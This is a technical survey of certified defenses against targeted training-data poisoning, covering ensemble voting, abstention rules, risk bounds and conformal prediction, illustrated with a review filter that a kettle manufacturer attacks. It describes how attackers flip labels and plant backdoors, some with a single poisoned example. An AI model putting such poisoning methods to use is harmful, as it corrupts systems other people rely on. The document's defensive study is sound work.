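Sosnin and colleagues measured how much the ranges overstate the danger on a task small enough to solve exactly. They trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points and let the attacker flip one label. The fast method took about two seconds and gave ranges with a combined width of 340. An exact solver took 54 minutes and found that the true combined width was 15. They tried every possible flip and confirmed that each end of each exact range matched a real attack.

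Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, do not use ranges. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large system of equations and yes-or-no decisions, then use a solver to search for the most damaging attack. Every complete solution the solver finds is a working attack. The solver also keeps an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the worst attack found does as much damage as this limit allows, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

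The experiments used linear models and 80 to 320 training examples, with a one-hour limit per problem. On 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver found the provably worst attack for up to five false labels. With six or more, it ran out of time and could give only an upper bound on the attack's effect. Earlier methods that bound training certified nothing on these tasks because their bounds are too loose for such small data sets.

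Even these exact figures do not measure the targeted risk, because the solver looked for the one corrupted training set that causes the most errors over the whole half-moons test set. The framework also allows an operator to certify a single review by solving a separate problem for it, but this is far from feasible for a filter with a neural network and 90,000 reviews. For now, the exact method is more useful for checking how loose the faster methods' bounds are.

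### From a stable label to a correct one

All of these methods certify stability, even when a paper says "correct". Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues call a prediction "certified correct" if it is stable and matches the true label. They can check the match on a test set because they have the labels. The site has no true label for a new review, so it can only learn that the prediction is stable.

A stable label is correct only if a vote trained on clean data would have labeled this review correctly, which is a further assumption. Even without an attack, the vote of 50 models on CIFAR-10 mislabels about 30 percent of the photographs. Certified accuracy leaves out these errors, even when they are stable.

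An operator who assumes more about the individual models can withstand a larger attack. Suppose that at most 20 of the 50 models would misjudge a review if all their data were clean. If 30 models vote "genuine", the label is correct even if the attacker changed nine examples. At least 21 of those votes come from models with clean data, and at most 20 such models can be wrong. The lead of 15 votes guaranteed stability against only seven changes.

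This is a correctness certificate, but its assumption is hard to defend for reviews written to fool the models. The models have the same design and learn from the same kind of reviews, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A manufacturer that copies the style of honest reviews may fool most of them at once without touching the training data. The site can use staff labels to measure how often more than 20 models are wrong about ordinary reviews, but the kettle review is not ordinary, so that rate may not apply to it.

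Any of the voting methods becomes an abstaining learner if the operator sets a minimum for the certificate. When the parts are disjoint, the site can withstand b changes by answering only if the leading label is ahead by at least 2b + 1 votes, and abstaining otherwise. If b is three, the lead must be at least seven, so the site answers when the vote is 30 to 15. An attacker limited to b changes may be able to turn an abstention into an answer, but only into the answer that the clean vote favoured.

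The attacker can also force the learner to abstain. Three changes can cut a lead of 12 to 6, which is below the minimum. For an answer to survive any attack, the prediction on the clean data must withstand 2b changes, because the attacker can use up b of them and the learner answers only if the prediction can still withstand b more.

Published figures for certified accuracy therefore overstate how much an abstaining learner will answer under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of ten changes, a vote of 50 models that always answers is guaranteed to label 46 percent of the images correctly. The abstaining version is guaranteed to answer correctly on only 19 percent, which is the always-answering vote's figure for twenty changes. With 250 models, the abstaining version's guarantee rises to 34 percent. At this budget, using more models with less data each raises the guarantee for a learner that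 abstains but lowers it for one that always answers.

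## What error to expect if the learner must always answer

If the shopping site has nobody to read doubtful reviews, its filter has to either publish or block every review. The operator then needs to know how many wrong answers an attacker could cause. The targeted poisoning risk measures this. It is the share of inputs on which an attacker who sees the input can cause an error, averaged here over random clean training sets.

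The attacker wins on an input if the learner already gets it wrong, or if some corruption would change the learner's answer to a wrong one. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* therefore shows that the risk is at least the larger of two quantities, the clean error and the share of inputs on which the attacker can change the learner's answer, and at most their sum. If the filter errs on 5 percent of reviews without an attack and an attacker could change its answer on 3 percent, the risk is between 5 and 8 percent.

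### When the attacker's share shrinks as the data grow

Suppose some classifier in the class fits the clean data, and the class is learnable without an attack. Learnable means that enough data brings the error as close to zero as the operator likes. Gao and colleagues prove that the class remains learnable under targeted poisoning if the budget b grows more slowly than the number of training examples m. This covers a manufacturer with a fixed number of accounts, or one whose budget grows as √m.

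The simplest learner in their proof trains on a random selection of √(m/b) examples. With a million examples and a budget of 100, this is the learner described earlier, which trains on 100 random examples. It resists the attack only if the attacker cannot see the selection. With more data, the selection is larger but less likely to contain a corrupted example.

Taking a vote among many models removes the need for secrecy. Gao and colleagues divide the data into about √(bm) parts and train one model on each, which in this example gives 10,000 models with 100 examples each. The attacker can reach at most 100 models, or 1 percent. Suppose each model, trained on clean data, errs on 2 percent of inputs. At most 6 percent of inputs can then get wrong answers from a third or more of the models. On the rest, more than two thirds of the models are right, and changing 1 percent of the votes cannot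 overturn that majority. With a hundred times as much data and the same attack budget, each model learns from 1,000 examples and the attacker can reach at most 0.1 percent of the models.

### When the attacker keeps a constant share

The error can be much higher if the attacker controls a constant share of the data, however small. For linear classifiers with three features, Gao and colleagues show that such an attacker can drive the risk close to 100 percent for any learner whose error without poisoning tends to zero.

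In their construction, half of the inputs lie on a circle above the origin and are labeled positive. The other half lie on a matching circle below it and are labeled negative, so a horizontal plane separates the two. To attack a target on the upper circle, the attacker relabels the examples on a short arc around it as negative and the directly opposite arc of the lower circle as positive. A steeply tilted plane through the origin now cuts off just these two arcs and fits all the data.

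The learner receives the same kind of training set it would get without an attack if the tilted plane were the true boundary. A learner that is accurate on clean data must therefore follow the tilted plane and get the target wrong. The attacker can do this to any point on either circle. A learner that can output more complicated rules might make an exception for the middle of the arc, so the attacker shifts the arc at random, keeping the target inside it.

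### The best possible rate when a classifier fits the clean data

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* shows that, for a constant share η in the realizable case, the lowest risk a learner can guarantee for every distribution is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension.

The learner that achieves this also takes a vote, but the size of its parts depends only on η. Each part has about 1/(7η) examples, or 143 if η is 0.1 percent. A training set of a million examples gives about 7,000 parts, and the attacker can reach at most 1,000 of them, roughly a seventh.

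Each model is trained with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, whose average error after k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1), or about 7 percent for d = 10 and k = 143. Therefore, at most 42 percent of inputs are misclassified by a sixth or more of the models. On all other inputs, fewer than a sixth of the models are wrong before the attack, and the attacker changes at most another sixth, so the correct label still gets the most votes. In general, this argument limits the risk to 42dη.

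A second argument shows that no learner can guarantee an error below the order of dη. Suppose reviews come in ten kinds, and the class includes every possible labeling of them. Nine are rare, each making up 0.05 percent of all reviews. In a training set of 100,000 reviews, each rare kind appears about 50 times, and an attacker with η = 0.1 percent can corrupt 100 training examples.

When the target belongs to a rare kind, the attacker can label all the examples of that kind however it likes, and the other kinds contain no clue about the right label. The attacker can make any learner that trusts those labels wrong, so the learner can do no better than guess. The nine rare kinds make up 0.45 percent of reviews, so the worst-case risk is at least about half of that. The risk grows with d because a targeted attacker can see which kind the target belongs to and use the whole budget there, whereas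 an attacker who has to choose one corruption for all inputs can hide the labels of only a few rare kinds.

This limit holds even if the learner makes random choices that the attacker cannot see, and the voting learner makes no random choices. In the realizable case, randomness therefore cannot improve the rate by more than a constant factor.

An operator may need a single linear classifier, for instance because it is easier to explain, but the voting learner's majority vote among linear classifiers is usually not linear. For linear classifiers of VC dimension d, some linear classifier always matches the vote wherever fewer than 1/d of the voting classifiers differ from the majority. A learner can output that classifier, but it needs larger majorities, and its guaranteed risk rises to order d³η. For d = 10 and η = 0.1 percent, d³η is 1, so the guarantee is empty.

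### Why the two results do not conflict

Linear classifiers through the origin in three dimensions have d = 3, so the voting learner keeps its risk to order 3η on the two circles. Gao and colleagues' attacker drives risk close to 100 percent there, but their theorem applies only to learners whose clean error tends to zero as the data grow. At a constant η, the voting learner lacks that property because each of its models learns from about 1/(7η) examples, however many the site collects.

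This makes it insensitive to the arcs. The two arcs together contain two thirds of the attacker's share, so each part has about 0.1 relabelled examples on average. About 91 percent of the models are therefore trained on data with no false labels, and they outvote the rest.

The same insensitivity does harm when the tilted plane is the true boundary. The learner then receives the same data and gives the same answers, so it misclassifies most inputs in the two arcs even without an attack. For η = 0.1 percent, the arcs contain about 0.07 percent of inputs, and more data does not remove this error. An operator who expects a constant share of the data to be corrupted has to accept a small permanent error to avoid a very large one under attack.

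### A coin that the attacker can tamper with

The situation is worse when honest labels are noisy. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* illustrates the difficulty with a coin game. Suppose many reviews consist only of the words "Great product", and half of these are fake. For a filter that reads only the text, each label is a coin toss, so no fixed rule can be wrong less than half the time. The training labels for this text are a record of earlier tosses. The attacker sees this record and the target's true label, and may change a share η of the record.

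Suppose the filter answers with the majority label. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is almost always within 2,000 of half a million. By changing about 2,000 labels, or 0.2 percent, the attacker can therefore nearly always make the wrong label the majority for each target. The filter's error approaches 100 percent, while blind guessing would be wrong only half the time. The attacker needs a smaller share of the labels as the record grows, because the typical lead grows only as √m.

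Every deterministic learner has this weakness. It must answer "fake" if all the labels are fake and "genuine" if all are genuine, or it would fail on a coin that always lands the same way. As the coin's bias moves from one extreme to the other, the chance that the learner answers "fake" rises continuously from 0 to 1, so at some bias the learner gives each answer half the time. A theorem by Michel Talagrand then implies that an attacker can reverse the learner's answer on almost any training set drawn at that bias by changing about √(m ln 2m) of the m labels, which is about 0.4 percent of them when m is a million.

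Deterministic learners do better when labels are mostly reliable before the attack. If the best classifier in the class has error ν, the voting learner has risk at most a constant times ν plus a constant times dη, provided its models come from an algorithm that tolerates noise. The constant on ν must be at least 2, because when labels are fair coin flips, the best classifier errs half the time and an attacker can make a deterministic learner err almost every time.

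### How random choices help

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that a learner can avoid this collapse by making random choices. For the coin, it can pick about 1/η labels at random, or 1,000 when η = 0.1 percent, and answer with their majority. An attacker who does not know which labels were picked expects to corrupt only one of them, and one label rarely changes the majority. On a fair coin, the attack raises the error from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent.

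A sample this small can miss a slight bias, but missing it adds little error. If 51 percent of the reviews are fake, the learner picks the rarer label about a quarter of the time. Picking that label raises its error rate by 2 percentage points, so the average increase is about half a point.

A learner's *excess error* is the amount by which its error under attack exceeds the clean error of the best classifier. No learner can keep its excess error much below √η for every coin, and √η is about 3.2 percentage points when η = 0.1 percent. If 53.2 percent of the reviews are fake, always answering "genuine" gives an error about 6.3 points higher than always answering "fake", so a good learner must nearly always answer "fake". At 46.8 percent, it must nearly always answer "genuine".

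The learner's chance of answering "fake" has to climb from near 0 to near 1 between these two coins. The range contains about 32 steps of 0.2 points each, so the chance must rise by about 3 points on at least one of them. The attacker chooses the coin in the middle of that step, then makes fakes look slightly more common when the target is genuine and slightly less common when the target is fake. This adds about 1.5 points of error.

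A class of VC dimension d can contain d such coins with unrelated biases. If each coin supplies an equal share of the data, an attacker who concentrates on the target's coin can corrupt a fraction dη of its tosses, and the unavoidable excess rises to order √(dη). The proof draws the biases independently at random so that the learner cannot infer anything about one coin from the others.

### Sampling classifiers by their errors

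For general classes, training on a small random sample may not be enough, because a few false labels in the sample could change the resulting classifier completely. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* instead computes every classifier's error on the training data and picks one at random, favouring those with low error. A classifier h with training error err(h) has a probability proportional to

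exp(−t · err(h)), where t = √(ln N / η) and N is the number of classifiers.

For 1,000 classifiers and η = 0.1 percent, t is about 83. A classifier whose error is 1 percentage point above the lowest has 44 percent of the best classifier's probability, and one whose error is 10 points above the lowest has about 1/4,000 of it.

Corrupting a share η of the examples changes each classifier's error by at most η, so it multiplies each probability by at most e^(2tη), or about 1.18 here. If the learner would label the kettle review genuine 46 percent of the time, an attack can raise this to at most about 54 percent. Choosing a classifier at random also raises the average training error to as much as 8 percentage points above the lowest possible. A larger t would reduce this gap but make the predictions easier to change. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published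 result, uses the same method.

An infinite class needs one more step. The learner draws about √(d/(4η)) examples at random from the first half of the data and keeps one classifier for each way that the class can label them. It then uses the second half to make the random choice among these classifiers. For d = 10 and η = 0.1 percent, it draws 50 examples, few enough that the attacker probably has not corrupted any. But there may be 13 billion ways to label them. The result shows what error is possible when computing time is ignored, so an operator could not run this learner as it stands.

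### An attacker who sees the random bits

An attacker who knew which 1,000 tosses the coin learner had picked could corrupt enough of them to decide the majority. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that a learner can use its randomness in a different way that doesn't need to be kept secret, with no increase in the guaranteed error.

The new learner first works out the probability that the old one would answer "fake" for the input. It then draws one number r between 0 and 1 and answers "fake" if r is no greater than that probability. Suppose the probability for the kettle review is 80 percent on clean data, and the best attack within budget lowers it to 74 percent. An attacker who cannot see r makes that attack and gets the review through 26 percent of the time. An attacker who can see r gains nothing:

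- If r is at most 0.74, no attack within budget works.
- If r is between 0.74 and 0.80, the best attack works.
- If r is above 0.80, the review passes without an attack.

The total is again 26 percent. Lowering the probability as far as possible is an optimal attack for every r, so knowing r does not help the attacker choose an attack. With the original learner, the best corruption depended on which examples the learner had picked.

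The theorem assumes that the test input does not depend on r. If the site drew one r and used it for months, a manufacturer who learned it could tailor a review to it. The site should therefore draw r after a review arrives. It should also reuse that r for resubmitted copies, because a review with a 26 percent chance of passing will probably pass within three independent attempts.

### The two rates side by side

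The table compares the results for d = 10 and η = 0.001. The last two rows use the constants from the proofs.

| | Some classifier fits the clean data | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| What the bound limits | Total error under attack | Error above that of the best classifier |
| Rate | dη = 0.01 | √(dη) = 0.1, ignoring logarithms |
| Are random choices necessary? | No | Yes |
| Error no learner can avoid in the worst case | 0.03% | 0.3% |
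| Error the best learner is proven to stay below | 42% | No useful limit |

Cutting the attacker's budget η tenfold reduces the first rate tenfold but the second only by a factor of about 3. To bring the noisy rate down to 0.01, the site would have to limit the attacker to one example in 100,000.

The proven upper and lower limits lie too far apart to forecast the error itself well. The upper limit in the noisy case is 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), which drops below one half only when dη is under about a millionth. For larger dη, it guarantees nothing better than tossing a coin for every review. A larger training set does not remove the lower limit in the noisy case, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which the excess error is of order √(dη) at infinitely many training-set sizes.

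The noisy rate describes the worst case, in which many labels are nearly random. If the best classifier errs on 2 percent of reviews, the deterministic vote has a rate of ν + dη = 0.03, and the randomised learner has a rate of ν + √(dη) = 0.12. Both figures leave out constants, but they suggest that an operator with fairly clean labels should not switch to the randomised learner just because the worst case requires it.

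### What the average means for a single review

A risk of 1 percent is an average over all reviews, and the chance of error on a particular review can be much higher or lower. In the example with ten kinds of review, if a learner trusts its labels, an attacker can cause an error on nearly every review of the nine rare kinds. The same learner is safe on the common kind, which makes up more than 99 percent of reviews, so its average risk is only about 0.45 percent.

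The operator also cannot treat the kettle review as a random draw, because the manufacturer wrote it and may have chosen an unusual product category or style that has few honest examples on the site. If one in 10,000 reviews on the site comes from the manufacturer, a filter with a risk of 1 percent could be wrong about all of the manufacturer's reviews.

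## Deciding when to abstain

A site that can pay people to read some of its reviews needs a rule for when the filter should abstain and leave a review to them. The standard rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), compares the average cost of answering with the cost of abstaining. Suppose a wrong label costs the site 100 and having an employee read a review costs 5. If the filter's label has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, answering costs 3 on average, so the filter should answer. If the chance is 8 percent, it should abstain. The break-even point is 5/100, or 5 percent.

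The filter can work without a label's exact probability because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it matters only whether the probability meets the threshold. If the rule requires a label to be at least 80 percent likely, labels that are 88 and 96 percent likely lead to the same decision. An upper limit on the chance of error can therefore be enough, and a robustness level can supply one.

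### From a robustness level to a decision

If the target function is in the hypothesis class, a label guaranteed against up to k corrupt training examples can be wrong only if more than k are corrupt. The chance that the label is wrong is therefore at most the chance that more than k examples are corrupt. If that chance is below 5 percent, the site should answer.

The calculation below is not taken from Chow or from Balcan and colleagues. It combines Chow's rule with their levels, and all the numbers are invented. The site trains on 90,000 labels, without the purchased collection, and its abuse team estimates the following chances:

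- 80 percent that nobody planted any false labels
- 16 percent that someone planted up to 200, using verified purchases
- 3 percent that someone planted between 201 and 1,700, using open accounts as well
- 1 percent that someone planted more than 1,700, because the team misjudged what an attacker can do

The filter labels three reviews "genuine", each with a different level.

| Review | Level | Chance of more corruption, at most | Expected cost of answering, at most | Decision |
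|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 100 | 20% | 20 | An employee reads it |
| Lamp | 300 | 4% | 4 | Publish |
| Blender | 1,700 | 1% | 1 | Publish |

The toaster review may be much safer than the table suggests, because an attacker with 150 false labels may have aimed them at a different review. A chance below 5 percent justifies an answer, but a limit above 5 percent means only that the site lacks sufficient reason to trust the label. It doesn't prove that the label is risky.

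The site should also account for the chance that the target function lies outside the hypothesis class. If it estimates that chance at 2 percent, it adds 2 to each cost. The lamp review now costs up to 6 and goes to an employee, while the blender review costs up to 3 and does not. The learner of Blum and Saless takes the budget as an input, so a site using it also adds the chance that the target is too complex for the guarantee, then picks a budget that keeps the total below 5 percent.

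Costs can also differ between labels and between reviews. Blocking an honest review might cost only 20, which moves the break-even point for the label "fake" to 25 percent. If the filter had labelled the toaster review "fake" at the same level, the site could have blocked it automatically. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining depends on the input. If a long technical review costs 15 to read, the filter would answer whenever the chance of error is below 15 percent.

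### Where the probability could come from

The abuse team can base its estimates on past cases, the price of accounts and the number of fraud rings it found late. It should raise its estimates for products whose sellers have a history of manipulation, because reviews of those products are more likely than most to come with planted labels.

An audit can improve these estimates. Suppose employees recheck 500 of the 90,000 training labels, chosen at random, and find no false ones. If more than 300 labels were false, an audit would have this result less than a fifth of the time. Combining this result with the team's estimates lowers the chance of more than 300 false labels from 4 percent to at most 0.7 percent. The lamp review can then be published even with the 2 percent allowance for a wrong class. At 5 per label, the audit costs 2,500 and pays for itself after about 1,100 reviews like this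 one.

The same audit helps less with the toaster review, because a sample of 500 will often miss 101 false labels among 90,000. The chance of more than 100 false labels therefore falls only from 20 percent to at most 11 percent. Random audits are good at ruling out large attacks, but reviews with low levels are still vulnerable to small ones.

Good accuracy on a clean test set is a poor guide to how much of the training data is corrupted. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoor attacks on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and the other Fashion-MNIST, succeeded at least 96.7 percent of the time. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on the digits. On Fashion-MNIST, the largest loss was 3.3 points, with 20 percent of the data poisoned. Flipping labels reduced clean accuracy visibly more, so an accuracy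 check is more likely to detect flipped labels than a backdoor.

The site also cannot assume that an attacker with very few examples is harmless. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a single poisoned example plants a backdoor with high probability. The attacker needs only rough knowledge of the input range and the training settings. For a model without certificates, the site may therefore have to estimate the chance that even one example is corrupt.

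### Why the model's own confidence is no substitute

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, but this score is unreliable in Chow's rule when the training data may be poisoned. The model learns the score and the label from the same data, so an attacker can change both. Suppose a nearest-neighbour filter uses the share of the vote as its confidence. If the manufacturer replaces all of the kettle review's neighbours labelled "fake" with ones labelled "genuine", the vote becomes unanimous, and the filter reports 100 percent confidence in the wrong label.

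Corrupted scores also undermine the error estimates that Chow's rule makes possible. Chow showed that an operator can calculate the error rate without true labels, using how the share of rejected inputs changes with the threshold. If tightening the threshold from 5 to 4 percent rejects another 2 percent of reviews, those reviews had about a 4.5 percent chance of error and were adding about 0.09 percentage points to the overall error rate. This calculation works only if the scores are accurate. After an attack, it may give a low error rate even though the filter is wrong about the attacker's target.

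*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose an action without reasoning first, and planted misleading material in their inputs. Across eight combinations of model and planted material, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6.9 to 52.8 percentage points, and it exceeded 38 points in six of them. Raising the confidence threshold rejected more predictions but did not reliably remove the wrong ones, many of which had very high confidence. The experiment shows that confidence scores that are accurate on clean inputs can fail under attack. Because it did not poison the training data, it does not show how often targeted errors caused by poisoning would pass a confidence threshold.

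Measured error rates are still useful alongside a stability certificate, such as one from a vote among separately trained networks. The operator has to add the chance that corruption exceeds the amount the certificate covers to the chance that the vote would have been wrong on clean data. If these are 4 and 2 percent, the total is 6 percent and the site should abstain. The operator can estimate the second chance from trusted labels on similar reviews, but that estimate is a poor guide to a review written to fool the filter.

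### When the attacker wants an abstention

To delay an honest kettle review, a competitor has to push the review's level below the site's required level, and each corrupted example can lower it by at most one. Based on the abuse team's estimates, the site requires a level of 200, because the chance of more than 200 corrupted examples is 4 percent. A review with a level of at least 400 on clean data still has at least 200 after an attacker corrupts 200 examples, so it gets its answer. Such reviews make up the robustly reliable region for a budget of 200. A review with a clean level of 250 is outside the region, and 51 well-chosen corruptions may be enough to send it to an employee.

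An attacker can also fill the queue without touching the training data, by posting thousands of borderline reviews. The extra work weakens the filter's standard by changing the costs in Chow's rule. If overtime and delays raise the cost of reading a review from 5 to 25, the break-even chance of error rises to 25 percent. Under the rule, the site would then publish the toaster review, with its 20 percent limit, unread. The site can limit how many reviews each account may add to the queue and reserve some staff time for products that attract manipulation. It should not let the required level fall automatically whenever the queue grows.

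### Who waits, and what happens to the review

The filter abstains most often where it has few honest examples or where the input lies close to the boundary, so some people, such as customers who review unusual products, may have to wait repeatedly. If the site counts only its employees' wages as the cost of abstaining, it ignores how the delays affect these customers.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) mentions two common fallbacks, a conservative default, as in content moderation, and human review, as in medical diagnosis. A default takes little effort, but it gives the attacker a predictable result. If the site publishes every review on which the learner abstains, the kettle manufacturer only needs to force an abstention. If the site blocks them all, a competitor can use the same attack to suppress honest reviews. Holding the review for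 a limited time is safer, provided somebody then looks at it.

Human review works only if people judge these cases better than the filter does. If employees misjudge 3 percent of the reviews they receive, an abstention costs 5 for the reading and 3 for their errors, so the break-even chance rises to 8 percent. The site should measure this error rate on difficult reviews, because those are the ones the filter passes on. It should also hide the filter's label from the employees, who might otherwise follow it.

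The site can instead collect cleaner data and rerun the filter. One new honest label raises a level by at most one, so raising the toaster review from 100 to 200 takes at least 100 new labels and costs at least 500. That isn't worth the cost for one review, since an employee could read it for 5. It can be when several hundred similar reviews need a decision, because the same labels may raise all their levels.

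A second model helps if an attacker cannot reach its data. Suppose the site trains another robustly reliable learner on only the 5,000 staff labels. If the employees made no mistakes and the target function is in the hypothesis class, the site can trust any label this learner guarantees at level 0, however many open accounts the manufacturer controls. The learner will guarantee labels for fewer reviews than the main filter, but these may include some that the main filter could not guarantee. If the two learners guarantee different labels for the toaster review, then the main data contain more than 100 false labels, some staff labels are wrong, or the hypothesis class does not contain the target function. A second model trained on the same votes, or using a representation learned from them, would not provide this check.

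### Giving a set of labels

A filter with more than two labels can also abstain in part by returning a set of possible labels. For one review it might return "genuine or paid for", which rules out "off topic". *Conformal prediction* builds such sets using calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. It scores how well each label fits each input, then chooses a cutoff that about 90 percent of the true labels in the calibration data reach. For a new input, it returns every label whose score reaches the cutoff. The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90 percent, provided that the calibration and test examples come from the same source. The operator can choose a different percentage.

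Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, protect conformal prediction sets against an attacker who corrupts the training data, the calibration data or both. They train classifiers on separate parts of the training data and score each label by its share of the votes. They also divide the calibration data, build one prediction set from each part, and keep the labels that appear in enough of those sets. For each input, they calculate whether an attacker with a given budget could remove a label from the final set or add one to it.

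Their experiments on CIFAR-10 aimed for 90 percent.

| Data the attacker can corrupt | Average labels per set | Corrupted examples | Sets that provably lose no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
| Training | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
| Both | 3.41 | 3 in each | over 31% |

Protecting the training data is much harder. The sets of predicted labels contain, on average, over three of the ten possible labels, and only about a third of the sets are guaranteed against four corrupted examples. Scholten and Günnemann attribute part of the difficulty to each classifier being less accurate because it trains on less data.

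These guarantees start from the set that clean data would have produced, but an operator sees only the set produced by data that may be corrupt. If that set has a certificate that no attack could add a label, then restoring the clean data would not add one either, which means the attacker has not removed the true label. A certificate that no label can disappear does not rule out such a removal, so an operator who worries about missing labels needs the certificate against additions.

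Either way, the certificate is about stability. The 90 percent is an average over inputs, so the kettle review can be among the other 10 percent even without an attack. With only two labels, the method also adds little to ordinary abstention, because a set containing both "fake" and "genuine" leaves the whole decision to someone else.

### Streams in which some abstentions are free

Chow's rule penalizes every abstention. In the sequential model of *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, an attacker can insert inputs into a stream but cannot falsify their labels. The learner incurs a penalty for every wrong answer, but only for abstentions on inputs the attacker did not insert.

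*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* gives a learner that knows the distribution of honest inputs. The learner keeps all the classifiers that fit the labels so far and measures how much they disagree on random honest inputs. For each new input, it calculates how much disagreement would remain under each label. If a lot would remain under both, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more. When a prediction is wrong, the true label removes at least a quarter of the disagreement, so the learner cannot make many mistakes before little disagreement is left. For a class with d = 1 and a million inputs, it makes at most 48 mistakes and abstains on at most two honest inputs on average.

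The bounds on mistakes and abstentions are much higher when the learner does not know the distribution. Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension d, against an attacker who fixes the injected inputs in advance. Their bounds on mistakes and on abstentions for inputs the attacker did not inject both grow as T^(3/4), where T is the length of the stream, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. The newer learner reduces this growth to √T. For a million inputs, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000.

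*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* shows why no learner can do much better, even when d = 1. Suppose the attacker splits a million inputs into 1,000 blocks of equal length. Only one block, chosen at random, contains honest inputs, and the labels in one block don't help predict those in the next. Each time the learner abstains, the chance that the input was honest is 1 in 1,000. Each time it answers, its chance of a mistake is about the same until the block's rare positive input has appeared. Over a million inputs, the expected total of mistakes and abstentions on honest inputs is therefore on the order of 1,000, whatever the learner does.

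*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends the model to threshold rules with random label errors, where a single label is no longer enough to rule out a classifier. The attacker still doesn't choose which labels are wrong. Heinzler also points out that a learner can't count how many honest inputs it abstained on, because the injected inputs are never identified. An operator could estimate this number by adding some known honest inputs to the stream.

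The model suits systems that soon receive the correct label. One example is a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work before evaluating the condition. A wrong guess wastes that work, while abstaining only delays it. Researchers have also studied a version in which the learner sees the label only if it made a prediction. The shopping site has the opposite problem, because it gets correct labels for the reviews its employees read but seldom for those the filter classified. It also has to pay an employee to read an injected review, so abstaining on one isn't free.

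### The case for always answering

Some systems have nobody who can take over a decision, or no time to hand it over. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* gives the example of a self-driving car that passes control to its driver when it meets unfamiliar weather or signs. This works only if the driver is awake and has a few seconds to react.

Abstentions can also cost more than the errors they prevent. For a linear classifier with 1,000 evenly spread features and 1 percent corruption, an attacker could force abstention on about 96 percent of inputs. In the worst case, employees would have to read nearly every review, at an average cost of about 4.80 per review. If a filter that always answers is wrong on about 2 percent of reviews under attack, its errors cost an average of 2 per review. By the logic of Chow's rule, the site should use that filter without employee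 review and accept its errors.

This argument holds if the 2 percent is a true average over targeted reviews and every error costs the same. An attacker will try to make both assumptions false. The manufacturer concentrates on the reviews where an error benefits it most, and those may also be the ones where an error costs the site or its customers most. If false praise for an unsafe kettle costs 5,000 instead of 100, paying an employee 5 to read the review is worthwhile even when the chance of error is only 0.2 percent.

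The site can also use different policies for different reviews. A robustly reliable learner can label every input and mark the labels whose level is too low, and the site can then act on the marked labels reversibly. For example, it could publish a marked review but leave it out of the product's star rating until an employee has checked it. If the staff can read 10,000 reviews a month, they should start with the marked reviews for which the chance of excess corruption multiplied by the harm from an error is highest. The marked reviews they don't reach get an answer without a guarantee, as they would have from a filter that always answers.

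If an action is irreversible and nobody can step in, a low level cannot change what the system does at that moment. But before deployment, the operator can use low levels to identify which inputs need more trusted data or a safer default action.
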